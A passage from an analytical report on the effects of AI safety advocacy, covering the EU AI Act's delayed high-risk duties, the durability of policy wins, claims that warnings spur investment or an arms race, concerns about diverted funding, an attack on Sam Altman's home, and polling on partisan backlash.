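Legislation is harder to undo, but governments can delay it. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect a few days before that deadline delayed them until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also delayed duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The same amendment tightened the Act against one present harm by banning apps that create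 fake nude images.

The delay did not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to AI safety organisations. But *The current bottleneck* warns that regulators may never impose meaningful penalties under the Act, citing the weak enforcement of the EU's law on social media.

Success in blocking a law may also be temporary. Five months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, so the groups that had opposed the moratorium had to defend state laws again. A fair measure of influence would therefore include how long a gain lasts and how much money and effort it takes to keep, but few organisations report this.

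### Unintended effects

Critics have long argued that warnings about powerful AI help bring it about by making the technology look valuable to investors. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such warnings had caused the recent investment boom.

The argument is stronger for the founding of the companies than for the later boom. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, with helping DeepMind find funding and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed giving a fierce critic this credit, and both companies might have existed anyway. But Open Philanthropy did commit $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. People who feared advanced AI helped build the industry that they or their allies now campaign against.

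Warnings might also encourage competition between countries. Swoboda and colleagues summarise this argument from *Nature*'s editors and the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks a focus on existential risk can worsen an AI arms race. Governments already had commercial and military reasons to compete, and no study has isolated the effect of the warnings. The effect probably depends on what campaigners say. A government has little reason to build superintelligence first if it believes nobody can control it, but a strong reason if it believes a rival could use it to dominate the world. Organisations that rely on national security arguments therefore run a greater risk of encouraging competition.

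AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, is more concerned that research on controlling superhuman AI diverts money from work on present harms. It points to the grants that OpenAI has offered for such research since 2023. The grants show that this research attracts money, but not that OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on present harms.

Violence is a rarer but more serious danger. The man arrested after the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026 had written online about existential risk, and officers reportedly found a list of other AI executives' names and addresses in his bag, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Two other people arrested within 48 hours for shooting at the house reportedly had no connection with him. One case cannot establish that campaigns make violence more likely, but it gives organisations a reason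 to be careful about how they describe individual executives, especially as anger seems to be effective at moving people to act.

Polls show little sign of the partisan backlash that some advocates fear. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. The clearest backlash has come from the industry, in Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act.
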